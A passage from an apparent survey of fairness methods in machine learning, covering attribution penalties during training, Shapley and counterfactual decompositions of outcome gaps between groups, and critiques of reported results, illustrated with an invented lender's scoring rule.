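Newer work also applies data attribution to individuals. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (Kim, Mitchell and Wang, 2026) examines whether the prediction for a person would change if a few training labels were different. This could matter to someone who suspects that biased past decisions led to their refusal, even if changing the sex or race in their application would make no difference.

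Testing every possible set of label changes is infeasible, because changing 10 labels in 10,000 records gives about 2.7 × 10³³ alternative datasets. Kim and colleagues instead rank the labels in two ways. They fit a linear regression, in which each training label has an exact weight in the person's prediction, and they look for training records that activate the same neurons in the network as the person does. They then flip the highest-ranked labels and retrain, and flip more if the prediction has not changed. The auditor can restrict the flips to suspect labels, such as those of people from the same protected group with the same outcome.

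Kim and colleagues tried the method on more than 1,100 test cases from seven datasets. It was not guaranteed to change every prediction, but where it did, it flipped only a small subset of labels. Influence functions were less effective at finding such changes and took longer. If flipping a set of labels changes the prediction, the decision depends on those labels. To show that the decision was unfair, someone must still establish that the labels were biased, perhaps by checking the original loan files.

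Other recent work examines how reliable these estimates are. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that the records with the most influence individually may not form the most influential group, because their effects interact. This is a concern for the second variant of IFFair, which adds up the estimated effects of many records to choose their weights.

Training is also partly random. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) notes that the same dataset can produce different models because the starting parameters and the order of the records vary. It proposes estimating how a change in the data shifts the distribution of outputs over many training runs. It also shows that influence functions follow from this approach without assuming that the loss is convex, an assumption neural networks violate. This gives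 influence functions a better theoretical basis for neural networks, but it does not correct the poor estimates that Gopher's developers found. For a borderline applicant, retraining on unchanged data may reverse the decision, so an auditor who flips labels should compare several runs with the flips and several without.

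## Controlling explanations during training

Editing the training data leaves the model free to learn whatever rule fits the edited records. A developer can instead build the explanation into training. Training normally searches for the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest prediction loss, and the developer adds a second term:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{pred}}(\theta) + \lambda\,P\big(\phi(\theta)\big)$$

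Here $\phi(\theta)$ denotes the model's attributions to its inputs, $P$ is a penalty that grows as they depart from what the developer wants, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. Training uses gradients, so the attributions must change smoothly with the parameters. Integrated gradients meet this requirement. Exact Shapley values take too long to recompute at every step, so developers use faster substitutes.

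A penalty of this kind acts directly only on the explanation. Whether decisions change too depends on what $P$ measures.

### Penalties on identity words

The first uses were in text classifiers that had learned to treat the names of groups as insults. In *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, Liu and Avci (2019) trained a neural network to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. The network gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085, and integrated gradients attributed most of the first score to the word "gay". They then retrained the network, using the sum of the squared attributions of a list of identity words as the penalty, and the two sentences scored 0.141 and 0.144.

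On test sentences built from templates, the differences in false positive rates, summed over identity words, fell from 2.77 to 0.01. This was almost guaranteed, because the sentences differ only in the identity word and the penalty trains the model to ignore it. Of the real comments that contained identity words, the model wrongly flagged 0.8%, down from 1.1%. F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged comments that are toxic) and recall (the share of toxic comments that the model flags), rose from 0.728 to 0.752 on the full test set. Replacing every identity word with the same placeholder completely removed the disparity on the templates but lowered F1 to 0.607. The penalty's main drawback was that training took 30 minutes instead of 1.

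Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, applied a similar penalty to BERT, a language model that they had fine-tuned to detect hate speech on the social network Gab. Their attribution masks a word and averages the change in the hate score over many versions of the surrounding text. The penalty therefore discourages the model from reacting to the word itself but still lets it react to the word in a hateful context. They tested for false alarms on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that mention one of 25 identity words, on the assumption that none contains hate speech:

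| Model | F1 on Gab | Recall on Gab | Accuracy on news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 67.9% | 66.8% | 77.8% |
| Identity words deleted | 63.4% | 60.1% | 89.8% |
| Light penalty | 69.5% | 69.0% | 83.2% |
| Heavy penalty | 66.7% | 69.4% | 90.1% |

The heavy penalty removed as many false alarms as deletion did, and the model caught 69% of the hateful posts, compared with 60% after deletion. Changing the model's explanations also improved its outcomes here because its errors came from a few words that people could identify in advance. A lender has no such list of inputs to ignore, because proxies for protected traits may also predict repayment.

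### Penalties on differences between groups

Hickey, Di Stefano and Vasileiou (2020) of Experian, a credit reporting company, approached this problem as an outside auditor would in *Fairness by Explicability and Adversarial SHAP Learning*. Their auditor sees each person's score and group and fits a simple model to explain the scores. The lender's model passes if group membership gets the same average attribution in both groups.

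In the simplest version, the auditor fits a straight line, $\text{score} = \alpha + \beta A$. The Shapley value of $A$ for person $i$ is then $\beta(a_i - \bar a)$, where $\bar a$ is the average of $A$, and the training penalty is the sum of the squares of these values. Because $A$ is a single yes-or-no input, the line passes through the two group averages, and $\beta$ equals the difference in mean scores. For the lender's rule from the first section, this difference is 0.25 in favour of men, even though the rule does not use sex. Penalising the attribution therefore always penalises the outcome gap, but only because $\beta$ is that gap. An auditor's model with more inputs would not tie the attribution to the gap in this way.

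Most later methods compare the attributions that the model gives to its inputs. *Fairness and Explainability* (2022) objected that the link between bias and the distance between two groups' explanations is disputed, because deciding which differences matter takes expert knowledge. It proposed comparing the quality of each group's explanations instead. Germino, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Difference*, avoided part of the objection by comparing each person with a copy who differs only in the protected attribute. Their measure, EDiff, adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of attributions. A second network learns to estimate Shapley values while the main one trains, so they do not have to be computed from scratch.

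Their full loss combines F1, the statistical parity gap and EDiff. To separate the effects, Germino and colleagues trained networks on nine datasets with different combinations of these parts and ranked eight versions from best to worst. Networks trained for F1 alone had an average rank of 6.67 on statistical parity. Adding the parity penalty improved this to 5.33, and adding EDiff instead improved it almost as much, to 5.65. This is fairly good evidence that the explanation penalty affects outcomes, although ranks do not measure the size of the effect. Like the discriminative risk that FairSHAP reduces, EDiff can miss a gap that comes entirely through proxies.

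Outcomes can also be equal when attributions are far apart. In one trial on law school data, a network trained by another method to equalise outcomes had a parity gap of 0.0003, but its EDiff was 0.43, compared with an EDiff of 0.03 for the three-part loss. The network had lowered men's scores for being men, which offset their advantage on other inputs.

### Group Counterfactual Integrated Gradients

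Cases like this have led researchers to treat procedural fairness as a separate goal. Procedural fairness means applying the same reasoning to similar people in different groups. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* defines it this way: among people with the same task-relevant inputs, explanations should have the same distribution in every group.

Its authors also built a training method for this goal. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, call it Group Counterfactual Integrated Gradients, or GCIG. It works as follows:

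1. For each group $g$ and true label $y$, calculate the average inputs of the people in that group with that label. These averages, $b_{y,g}$, are the baselines. The method updates them gradually during training but treats them as fixed when it calculates slopes, so that the model cannot lower the penalty by moving them.
2. For each person $x$ with label $y$, calculate integrated gradients twice, once from each group's baseline. The first result shows what distinguishes the person from a typical man with the same label, for example, and the second what distinguishes them from a typical woman.
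3. Scale both sets of attributions to length 1, so that only the relative importance of the inputs counts.
4. Take the distance between them as the person's disparity, and average it over the people with each label.

For two groups, the disparity is proportional to

$$V(x) = \left\| \frac{\mathrm{IG}(x;b_{y,0})}{\|\mathrm{IG}(x;b_{y,0})\|} - \frac{\mathrm{IG}(x;b_{y,1})}{\|\mathrm{IG}(x;b_{y,1})\|} \right\|$$

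The complete training method, FAIRX, adds this penalty and a separate penalty on outcomes, such as the equalized-odds gap, to the prediction loss. Each integrated gradient needs 8 to 16 passes through the network, which makes training about 8 to 16 times slower.

The lender example has no true labels, so the baselines here are the average man (0.8 for the job, 0.8 for the postcode) and the average woman (0.4 and 0.3). A woman with no stable job and an address elsewhere gets attributions of −0.40 for the job and −0.08 for the postcode against the men's baseline, and −0.20 and −0.03 against the women's. The differences, 0.20 and 0.05, are the same for every applicant and equal the attribution disparities from the first section. Because the lender's rule gives everyone the same weights, these differences reflect only that more men than women have stable jobs and favoured addresses.

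A later paper, *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), raises this objection to baselines that differ by group. In its example, one applicant earns $60,000 in a group that averages $50,000, and another earns $62,000 in a group that averages $55,000. Even if a model treated income identically for both, their income attributions would be in the ratio 10 to 7. Popoola and Sheppard's newer method uses a single baseline for both people in a comparison. GCIG is more exposed to this problem than the comparison in the example, because it compares a person only with themselves, so only the baselines differ.

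This flaw could help reduce outcome gaps, because penalising inputs whose averages differ between groups is a way of penalising proxies, but the scaling in step 3 undoes much of that benefit. If the lender drops the postcode and scores applicants on the job alone, the job receives all of the attribution, positive or negative, under either baseline. The two scaled attributions are then identical, so the disparity is zero even though men's mean score is still 0.20 higher.

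### What FAIRX changed

Popoola and Sheppard compared FAIRX with an unpenalised network and five established fairness methods on four datasets. The equalized-odds gap here is the difference in true positive rates plus the difference in false positive rates. The table shows averages over five splits of the data, first without penalties and then with FAIRX:

| Dataset | Disparity measure | Equalized-odds gap | F1 |
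|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.190 → 0.066 | 0.333 → 0.120 | 0.830 → 0.833 |
| COMPAS | 0.193 → 0.034 | 0.023 → 0.023 | 0.967 → 0.967 |
| Adult | 0.191 → 0.054 | 0.142 → 0.141 | 0.669 → 0.676 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.169 → 0.057 | 0.076 → 0.062 | 0.538 → 0.534 |

On the Adult dataset, the disparity measure fell by 72%, but the outcome gap did not change. Another method cut that gap to 0.061 while the disparity measure rose to 0.245. Across all 140 trained models, the equalized-odds gap explained only about 6% of the variation in the disparity measure, and the two had no detectable correlation on Adult or COMPAS separately.

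The gap narrowed considerably on German Credit, but FAIRX also penalises outcomes, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the explanation penalty. Separating the two effects requires a test that adds the penalties one at a time, which Popoola and Sheppard ran only on COMPAS. There the equalized-odds gap was 0.017 in all four versions. The explanation penalty alone lowered the disparity measure from 0.030 to 0.028, and both penalties together lowered it to 0.023. The starting value of 0.030 is also hard to reconcile with the 0.193 in the main results for an unpenalised network on the same data.

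The COMPAS results have a more serious problem. The F1 score is 0.967, while models in the FairSHAP experiments predicted reoffending on this dataset with about 67% accuracy. The two measures differ, but the F1 score is high enough that someone should check the inputs for leakage, which occurs when an input reveals the answer, such as a field that officials filled in after a new arrest. Leakage would also explain why the outcome gap was so small under nearly every method, since a model that makes few errors cannot distribute them very unequally.

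The newer method does have a test of the explanation penalty alone, on German Credit. The equalized-odds gap fell from 0.26 to exactly 0, with an F1 of 0.8235, probably because the network had stopped distinguishing between applicants. A network that treats all applicants alike has no gap of any kind. About 70% of the customers in this dataset are good credit risks, so a model that approves everyone has a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1, which gives the same F1 of $2 \times 0.7 / 1.7 = 0.8235$. Popoola and Sheppard also found that heavy explanation penalties push the model towards near-constant predictions.

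### When fairer reasoning narrows the gap

In *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide a cleaner test because their loss contains no outcome penalty. They match each person in the training data with the most similar person in the other group and penalise the difference between the pair's attributions, which they calculate from the slope of the model's output. This roughly doubled training time.

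After training, they measured procedural fairness with a different explanation method. They calculated SHAP attributions for 100 matched pairs and tested statistically whether the two groups' attributions came from the same distribution. The result is a p-value, where values near 1 mean that the test found no difference. It rose from an average of 0.158 to 0.917. The effects on accuracy and the statistical parity gap, averaged over ten runs, were:

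| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Statistical parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 85.1 → 84.0 | 18.0 → 15.4 |
| Bank, marital status | 86.2 → 83.0 | 15.0 → 6.9 |
| COMPAS, race | 68.1 → 68.3 | 23.9 → 26.1 |
| Default Credit, sex | 79.7 → 79.5 | 12.6 → 5.8 |
| Census Income, sex | 94.0 → 92.8 | 10.4 → 2.6 |
| Law school, race | 89.9 → 89.5 | 20.1 → 6.3 |
| Synthetic | 88.6 → 87.2 | 33.6 → 22.2 |

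The gap narrowed on six of the seven datasets, and accuracy fell by an average of 0.9 points. Wang and colleagues had resampled three of the datasets (Bank, Default Credit and Census Income) to widen gaps that were originally small. On COMPAS, the unpenalised network had hardly used race, so the penalty had little to correct. The same was true of the law school data, but the gap there still fell by two thirds.

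The networks in these experiments received the protected attribute as an input, and after training with the penalty, the attribute's SHAP attribution was close to zero on every dataset. Deleting the attribute from the inputs is a simpler way to remove its attribution. Wang and colleagues compared their method only with the unpenalised network, so their results do not show how much the penalty improves on deletion.

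To explain the remaining gaps, they distinguish two sources of unequal outcomes: bias in the dataset and unfairness in the model's reasoning. The synthetic data let them vary the dataset's bias while holding the fairness of the reasoning constant. Two of the inputs depend only on the true label, and a setting controls how unequally the labels are distributed between the groups. A model with fair reasoning had a gap of 1.2 points when both groups had the same share of favourable labels, while a model with equally fair reasoning had a gap of 22.2 points when the shares were about 65% and 35%.

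The lender's rule has this kind of gap too. Wang and colleagues measure dataset bias by the gap in favourable labels between groups, but that gap may come from wrong labels or from a real difference in repayment. An explanation penalty leaves part of the gap in place in both cases, which is clearly a failure only if the labels are wrong.

To remove the remaining gap, a model has to treat the groups differently. Wang and colleagues trained networks with three standard methods that target statistical parity directly. The gaps shrank, but the SHAP attributions of the protected attribute favoured the disadvantaged group, offsetting the difference in the data. *Does a Fair Model Produce Fair Explanations?* (2024) also warns that training for fair outcomes can make a network behave differently towards majority and minority groups. Wang and colleagues prefer to repair the data first and then train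 with the explanation penalty. On the real datasets, this left gaps of 0.2 to 5.3 points. But their repair removed information about the protected attribute from the inputs, which would narrow the gap under almost any training method.

### Differences that cancel

Attributions can also differ widely between groups when scores barely do. Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, derived the exact relationship for a common type of image classifier. A neural network turns the image into a list of internal features $h_1,\dots,h_D$, and a final linear step turns these into a score:

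$$s = c + \sum_{k=1}^{D} w_k h_k$$

The attribution of feature $k$ is $\phi_k = w_k h_k$, so the attributions add up to the score minus the constant $c$. Averages of sums are sums of averages. If $\Delta s$ is the amount by which a group's average score differs from the average of everyone with the same true outcome, and $\Delta\phi_k$ is the same difference for the attribution of feature $k$, then

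$$\Delta s = \sum_{k=1}^{D}\Delta\phi_k \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad |\Delta s| \le \sum_{k=1}^{D}|\Delta\phi_k|$$

The score gap is the signed sum of the attribution differences, and positive and negative differences can cancel. Suppose the lender adds a third input and subtracts 0.5 from the score of anyone with large debts, which 50% of men and 10% of women have:

| Input | Average attribution, men minus women |
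|---|---|
| Stable job | +0.20 |
| Favoured postcode | +0.05 |
| Large debts | −0.20 |
| **Gap in mean scores** | **+0.05** |
| **Sum of absolute differences** | **0.45** |

The gap in mean scores is now only 0.05, but the absolute differences total 0.45. Özbulak and colleagues call the share that cancels out the cancellation ratio, which here is $1 - 0.05/0.45$, or 0.89. A gap kept small by cancellation can grow if the population changes. If large debts became equally common among men and women, the gap would return to 0.25 without any change to the rule.

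Because of the inequality, a penalty that reduces the sum of absolute attribution differences to zero also closes the score gap, but one that reduces the sum only partway may not narrow the gap. For example, if the lender drops the debt input, the sum falls from 0.45 to 0.25 but the gap widens from 0.05 to 0.25. This is a good reason to penalise both the sum and the gap, as Özbulak and colleagues do.

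They fine-tuned 960 models on two medical tasks: classifying skin lesions as malignant or benign, with gender as the protected attribute, and detecting glaucoma, with race as the protected attribute. They trained models with each of three existing penalties on outcomes, alone and together with the attribution penalty. They then selected the model with the smallest equalized-odds difference among those whose balanced accuracy (the average accuracy on positive and negative cases) was within about one percentage point of the best unpenalised model's. Adding the attribution penalty lowered the equalized-odds difference in all six comparisons, by 9.0% to 38.7%. The largest reduction was from 5.99 to 3.67 points on skin lesions, and the smallest was from 7.20 to 6.55 points on glaucoma. Attribution disparity fell by 42.5% to 82.0%, and the cancellation ratio also fell in every comparison.

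These reductions are probably overstated. Özbulak and colleagues selected the settings and decision thresholds using the test images, so the reported gaps are partly due to chance. Chance also probably lowered the joint method's gaps more, because they tried 25 settings for each combination (5 strengths of one penalty paired with 5 of the other) but only 5 for each outcome penalty alone. If all settings were equally good and differed only by independent, normally distributed noise, the smallest gap among 25 settings would on average be about 2.0 standard deviations below the mean, compared with about 1.2 for the smallest among 5.

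The paper's main analysis fixes the decision threshold and measures the whole range of trade-offs between accuracy and fairness that each family of models achieves, rather than choosing a single best model. The joint families did 1.5% to 10.6% better on this measure, and all six confidence intervals excluded zero. The larger grid still helps, however, because extra settings can extend the range of trade-offs but cannot shrink it. A fair test would give both methods 25 settings and choose among them on separate validation images. Until someone runs that test, the size of the practical benefit is uncertain, and the derivation is the firmer of the paper's two contributions.

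### Interpretable models

A developer can also control the reasoning by training a model whose whole rule people can read. An additive model does this with one curve per input:

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

Each $f_j$ can take any shape, and a plot of it shows exactly how the score depends on that input. Amsterdam chose an interpretable model to screen welfare applications. The gap in mean scores is again the signed sum of the differences between groups, but each term now belongs to a named input, such as income, unlike the unnamed features inside an image classifier. The attributions don't have to be estimated, so approximation error cannot hide a difference. For a yes-or-no outcome, the curves usually add up to the logarithm of the odds, so the sum is exact on that scale but not for approval rates.

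The developer can restrict the curves during training. A monotonic constraint requires a curve never to fall, so that, for example, a higher income can never lower an applicant's score. Without it, a few unusual records can put a dip in the curve, and people in the dip receive lower scores for no good reason. The constraint prevents this, but it does not close a gap between groups, because a curve that always rises still gives a higher average score to the group with higher incomes.

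Developers can also edit a curve after the model has learned it. Suppose the lender's additive model subtracts 0.10 for a long break in employment, which 30% of women and 10% of men have had. That curve adds 0.02 to the gap between men's and women's mean scores. If the lender flattens it and leaves the other curves unchanged, the gap shrinks by exactly 0.02. If the lender instead retrains the model without that input, the other curves can change to reproduce part of its effect, just as the weight on a stable job grew from 50 to 54 points when the lender deleted sex from the training data. Flattening the curve therefore has a more predictable effect than deleting the input, although the remaining curves may no longer fit the data as well as they could.

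Wang and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with logistic regression, an additive model in which every curve is a straight line. They kept the protected attribute and the inputs only weakly correlated with it, trained the model, and then replaced the learned weight on the protected attribute with 100 different values. At a weight of zero, their measure of procedural fairness was at or near its maximum, but an outcome gap remained. The gap widened when the weight favoured the advantaged group, and it narrowed and then reversed as the weight shifted further in favour of the disadvantaged group. The networks they trained for statistical parity had learned a similar adjustment, but they needed SHAP to detect it, whereas in the logistic regression it is a single weight that can be read directly.

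## Explaining the outcome gap of a finished model

The curves of an additive model show directly where a gap in scores comes from. Other models need a separate calculation, and the standard methods explain only one person's score at a time. To explain a disparity, an auditor needs either numbers that add up to the gap or a way to compare explanations between groups. Researchers have adapted Shapley values, counterfactuals and causal graphs for this purpose. An auditor can usually apply these methods without retraining the model, but has to know which group each person belongs to.

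### Dividing the gap among inputs

Scott Lundberg, one of the developers of SHAP, presented a short method at a workshop in 2020 for calculating the attribution disparity of each input. As in the lender's example, these disparities add up to the gap in mean scores. A tutorial in SHAP's documentation, *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, also describes the method.

Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, reach the same total by changing the quantity that the Shapley formula explains. They replace the model's score $f(x)$ with

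$$g(x,a) = f(x)\cdot\frac{(-1)^a}{\Pr(A=a)}$$

where $a$ is the person's actual group, say 0 for men and 1 for women. The average of $g$ over the whole population is the gap:

$$\sum_{a}\Pr(A=a)\,\frac{(-1)^a}{\Pr(A=a)}\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid A=a] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid A=0]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid A=1]$$

To calculate the value of a set of inputs, the method keeps the person's own data for those inputs, fills in the rest from randomly chosen people, and averages $g$. The group $a$ stays fixed even if sex is one of the inputs filled in. With no inputs known, men and women have the same expected score, so the two terms cancel and the baseline is zero. The attributions therefore account for the entire gap.

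This version extends easily to other measures. For error rates, Begley and colleagues average only over people with the same true outcome $y$ and divide by $\Pr(A=a\mid Y=y)$. With $y=1$, the attributions add up to the gap in average scores among people who would repay. Begley and colleagues can also average over people who share a characteristic that someone has accepted as a legitimate reason for different treatment. The explained gap in the previous decade's work on training data similarly depended on a chosen input.

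### From scores to decisions

The gap in mean scores between groups can differ from the gap in their approval rates. The two are equal if a system approves each person at random with a probability equal to their score, but most lenders use a fixed cutoff. To explain a gap in these lenders' approval rates, an auditor has to replace $f(x)$ with the decision, coded as 0 or 1.

Explaining the gap in approvals instead of the gap in mean scores can change the result considerably. In the invented lender's rule, the postcode accounts for a fifth of the gap in mean scores but none of the 40-point gap in approvals at a cutoff of 0.5. At a cutoff of 0.75, which only applicants with both a stable job and a favoured postcode can reach, the approval gap is 52 points if the two inputs are independent within each sex. The postcode accounts for 30 of those points and the job for 22.

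*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) decomposes error rates with two rounds of Shapley values. The first round treats men and women as the players and gives each group a share of the model's true positive rate. The difference between the shares is proportional to the gap between the groups. The second round divides each group's share among the inputs. The paper also derives a significance test for each input. The test took 8 minutes, while repeated resampling of the data took more than an hour.

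They applied it to the Adult data, with a combination of five classifiers that used four inputs to predict high income. The true positive rate was 24.1 percentage points higher for men:

| Input | Contribution to the gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Age | +21.5 |
| Weekly hours | +14.0 |
| Years of education (not significant) | +3.4 |
| Marital status | −14.8 |
| **Total** | **+24.1** |

Marital status narrowed this gap, whereas Begley and colleagues found that it contributed heavily to the parity gap in their model of the same data. Both results may be correct, since the two models had different inputs and the decompositions explained different measures. The size and even the sign of an input's contribution to "unfairness" depend on the measure chosen.

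A feature's contribution also depends on the rule for dividing credit. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues tried five such rules, including the Shapley value, and the contribution of education ranged from −7.6 to +3.8 points. They settle such disagreements by majority vote, but the five calculations use the same data, so they are not independent evidence.

### Wrong inputs and wrong labels

A large contribution does not mean that the input is flawed. The SHAP tutorial demonstrates this with 10,000 simulated loan applicants whose true risk of default does not depend on sex. In one scenario, the records understate women's incomes. The model then predicts higher risk for women, and the decomposition correctly attributes the gap to reported income. The decomposition would look the same if women really earned less, so an auditor would need other evidence, such as payslips, to tell which is true.

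Errors in the labels are harder to trace. In another scenario, the records show 30% of women defaulting when the true figure is 40%. The error produces no gap at first, because none of the model's four inputs correlates with sex. When the simulation adds a shopping score that correlates with sex, the model uses it to reproduce the error. The decomposition then attributes the gap to the shopping score, although the score is accurate.

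The tutorial next combines this error with one that understates women's job histories. The two errors offset each other and the overall gap almost disappears, but the decomposition reveals both. Adding sex to the model's inputs distinguishes the two errors. The contribution of the shopping score moves to sex, because the label error depended on sex alone, while the contribution of job history stays where it was. This test is less conclusive with real data, because a contribution would also move to sex if men and women differed in something relevant that the lender had not recorded.

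### Comparing whole distributions

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) argues that Lundberg's decomposition is neither sufficient nor necessary to prove statistical parity. The objection holds if parity means that both groups have the same distribution of scores. Suppose every man scores 0.5, while half of the women score 0.2 and half score 0.8. The mean scores are equal, but a cutoff of 0.6 approves half of the women and none of the men. Two groups can also have identical scores even though individual inputs contribute differently to them.

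*Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) compares distributions of attributions instead of averages. It defines equal treatment as statistical independence between a person's group and their full set of attributions. Equal treatment implies statistical parity because a score is the sum of its attributions plus a constant. If the attributions have the same joint distribution in both groups, the scores must also have the same distribution.

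The reverse does not hold. Their counterexample shows that two groups can have equal approval rates even when the inputs affect their scores differently. A model adds two inputs. In one group, the first input averages 2 and the second averages −2, while in the other group the two inputs' distributions are swapped. The sums have the same distribution in both groups, so any cutoff approves the same share of each. But on average, the first input raises scores in one group and lowers them in the other, and the second input does the opposite.

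To test for such differences, Mougan and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Train the model on a third of the data.
2. Calculate attributions for the people in another third, leaving out the protected attribute, and train a second classifier, called the inspector, to guess each person's group from them.
3. On the remaining third, measure the inspector's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5.
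4. Test whether the AUC differs from 0.5, and examine the inspector to see which inputs revealed the group.

In simulations where groups differed only in an input that did not affect the outcome, the inspector correctly gave a negative result, while a classifier that predicted the group from the raw inputs gave a false positive. Mougan and colleagues also compared pairs of racial groups in US census income data and found higher AUCs for attributions than for scores. Education contributed strongly to the differences, and weekly working hours contributed less.

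The test shows less than the term "equal treatment" suggests. With an additive rule, it detects any group difference in an input that the rule uses, so the invented lender would fail even though it scores everyone by the same formula. A result near 0.5 does not prove equal treatment either, because the inspectors in the main experiments were logistic regressions, which can miss differences that a more flexible classifier would find.

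An earlier test, in *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (Jain, Reddy and Ghosh, 2019), used only the attributions of race. The researchers had no access to the COMPAS model, so they trained a copy to imitate its risk ratings. Race had an average absolute attribution of 0.05 in the copy, compared with 0.01 after they shuffled race at random among the defendants. This is evidence that race helped to predict the ratings, but a model that relied entirely on proxies could pass the same test.

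### The burden on refused applicants

The counterfactual measure called burden comes from *CERTIFAI* (2019). For the refused members of a group $G$, it is

$$\text{Burden}(G) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G} d(x_i, x_i^*)$$

where $x_i^*$ is the closest altered version of person $i$ that gets a favourable decision, and $d$ is the distance between the two. The distance combines the changes in numerical inputs with the share of categories that changed. To find $x_i^*$, the method generates many altered versions at random, keeps the closest ones that win approval, and repeatedly mutates and recombines them. It needs only the model's decisions.

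The user can also check individual cases by freezing inputs. For one person in the Adult data, the distance to a favourable prediction was about 1.59 with race frozen and 1.15 when race could change, which suggests that race had counted against them. Across the training data, Black people and people in the "Other" category had a higher burden than the remaining groups. However, *CERTIFAI* reports a test accuracy of 99.2% for the network, while models in the FairSHAP experiments reached only about 87% on this dataset. Anyone relying on the group results should first check for leakage.

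Burden is calculated only from people who were refused, so it can be equal for two groups with very different refusal rates, as it is at the invented lender's cutoff of 0.5. At the cutoff of 0.75 it is higher for women, with refused women needing 1.48 changes on average and refused men 1.11. Fragkathoulas and colleagues describe the normalised accuracy-weighted burden, which takes wrongful refusals into account. It adds up the distances for people in a group who deserved approval but were refused, then divides by the number of inputs and by the number of people in the group who deserved approval. This equals the false negative rate times the average distance per input. If a lender wrongly refuses 60% of creditworthy women and 20% of creditworthy men, and all of them need the same change, the ordinary burden is equal but the weighted burden is three times as high for women.

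Both measures depend on who chooses the counterfactuals. *Explain it in the Same Way!* (2022) presents a method for giving groups explanations that ask for changes of equal average size or difficulty, without altering the model or its decisions. The method addresses the risk that men might be told they need a small raise while women are told they need a large one. But if the original explanations already described the smallest possible changes, the method can equalise them only by asking some people for more than they need. An auditor should therefore calculate burden from the model, not from the explanations a lender has sent out.

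### PreCoF and FACTS

Burden measures how much people's inputs would have to change to reverse a decision, but not which inputs. *PreCoF* (Goethals, Martens and Calders, 2024) examines which inputs the counterfactuals change, and distinguishes explicit from implicit bias. Explicit bias exists if changing only the protected attribute reverses a decision. To look for implicit bias, the method trains the model without the protected attribute and counts how often each remaining input appears in each group's counterfactuals. For example, if part-time work appears in the counterfactuals of 60% of refused women and 20% of refused men, the model's use of working hours deserves investigation.

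Goethals and colleagues leave policymakers to decide whether such a difference is justified. The frequencies also describe only refused people, so they do not divide the approval gap into parts. At the lender's cutoff of 0.5, every refused applicant needs a stable job to be approved, so PreCoF would find no difference between men and women. At 0.75, the counterfactuals would include the postcode for 80% of refused women and 56% of refused men.

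FACTS, short for Fairness-Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups, starts from the possible actions. As Fragkathoulas and colleagues describe it, the method finds subgroups that share common characteristics, such as people with a secondary education who work part-time. Within each subgroup, it tries the same actions on protected and unprotected members and records the share of people for whom each action would reverse the refusal. It then ranks the subgroups by the size of the difference. Two of its criteria are:

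- **Equal effectiveness:** the same share of each group can obtain approval through at least one of the available actions.
- **Equal choice of recourse:** each group has the same number of actions that work for at least a chosen share $\phi$ of its members.

A model can meet the first criterion and fail the second. Suppose that 60% of refused men and 60% of refused women in a subgroup could obtain approval through at least one action. If three different actions each work for half of the men, but only one works for half of the women, the men have more choice at $\phi = 0.5$. Searching subgroups can also reveal a problem that does not show in the average for all women. But with many subgroups, some large differences will arise by chance, so an auditor should check them on new applicants.

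### Causal paths

Counterfactual methods usually change inputs as if they were independent, but a person who finds a stable job may also move to a better postcode. Shapley decompositions also credit each input separately, ignoring how one may have caused another. Fragkathoulas and colleagues describe a method that divides the disparity among causal paths from the protected attribute to the outcome. It shares the acronym FACTS with another method, but here it stands for Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition.

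In the lender's case, one path could run from sex to job to score, and another from sex to job to postcode to score. A decomposition by inputs attributes the second path's effect to the postcode. A decomposition by paths is more useful for designing a remedy because it shows that this effect also runs through the job, so equal access to stable jobs would narrow both parts of the gap.

Causal explanations rest on assumptions that the data usually cannot confirm. The analyst must know which variables affect which, and must account for hidden causes that influence several of them. If people find stable jobs because they live in a favoured postcode, rather than the reverse, the same numbers lead to a different remedy. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) argues that explicit causal models are nevertheless necessary, because criteria based on statistical independence cannot address how unfairness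 arises. Popoola and Sheppard accept the appeal of causal models but note that accurate graphs are difficult to build, so they compare similar people from different groups instead.

### Dropping the inputs that explanations flag

*Hybrid processing for algorithmic fairness* (Alves, 2022) develops FixOut, a method that uses explanations of a model to repair it. FixOut lists the model's most important inputs with an explanation method such as SHAP and checks the list for sensitive ones. If there are several, it trains a new model without each sensitive input in turn and another without any of them, then averages the new models' predictions. Alves applied FixOut to German Credit, Adult and law school data, and later to text, assessing reliance on sensitive inputs separately from accuracy and group fairness measures.

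FixOut's ensembles need separate assessment because averaging reduces the use of a sensitive input without eliminating it. If the list of sensitive inputs contains sex and race, FixOut trains three models, and only the one without race still uses sex. The ensemble's Shapley attributions are the averages of its models' attributions, so if the model without race relies on sex as much as the original did, the ensemble relies on it a third as much.

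What happens to the outcome gap depends on the inputs that remain. For a linear model that a developer fits by least squares, the effect has a simple formula. Let $c$ be the weight on the protected attribute, which is also its direct contribution to the gap in mean scores, and let $R^2$ be the share of the variation in the attribute that the other inputs explain. If the developer drops the attribute and refits the model, then

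$$\text{new gap} = \text{old gap} - c\,(1-R^2)$$

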